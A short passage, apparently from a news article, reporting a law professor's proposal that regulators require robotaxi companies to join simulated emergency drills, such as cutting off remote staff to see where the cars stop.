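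Robotaxi companies can rehearse for emergencies. Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley co-wrote a paper, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, proposing that regulators require these companies to take part in simulated emergencies. One useful drill would be to disconnect the remote staff and see where the cars stop.
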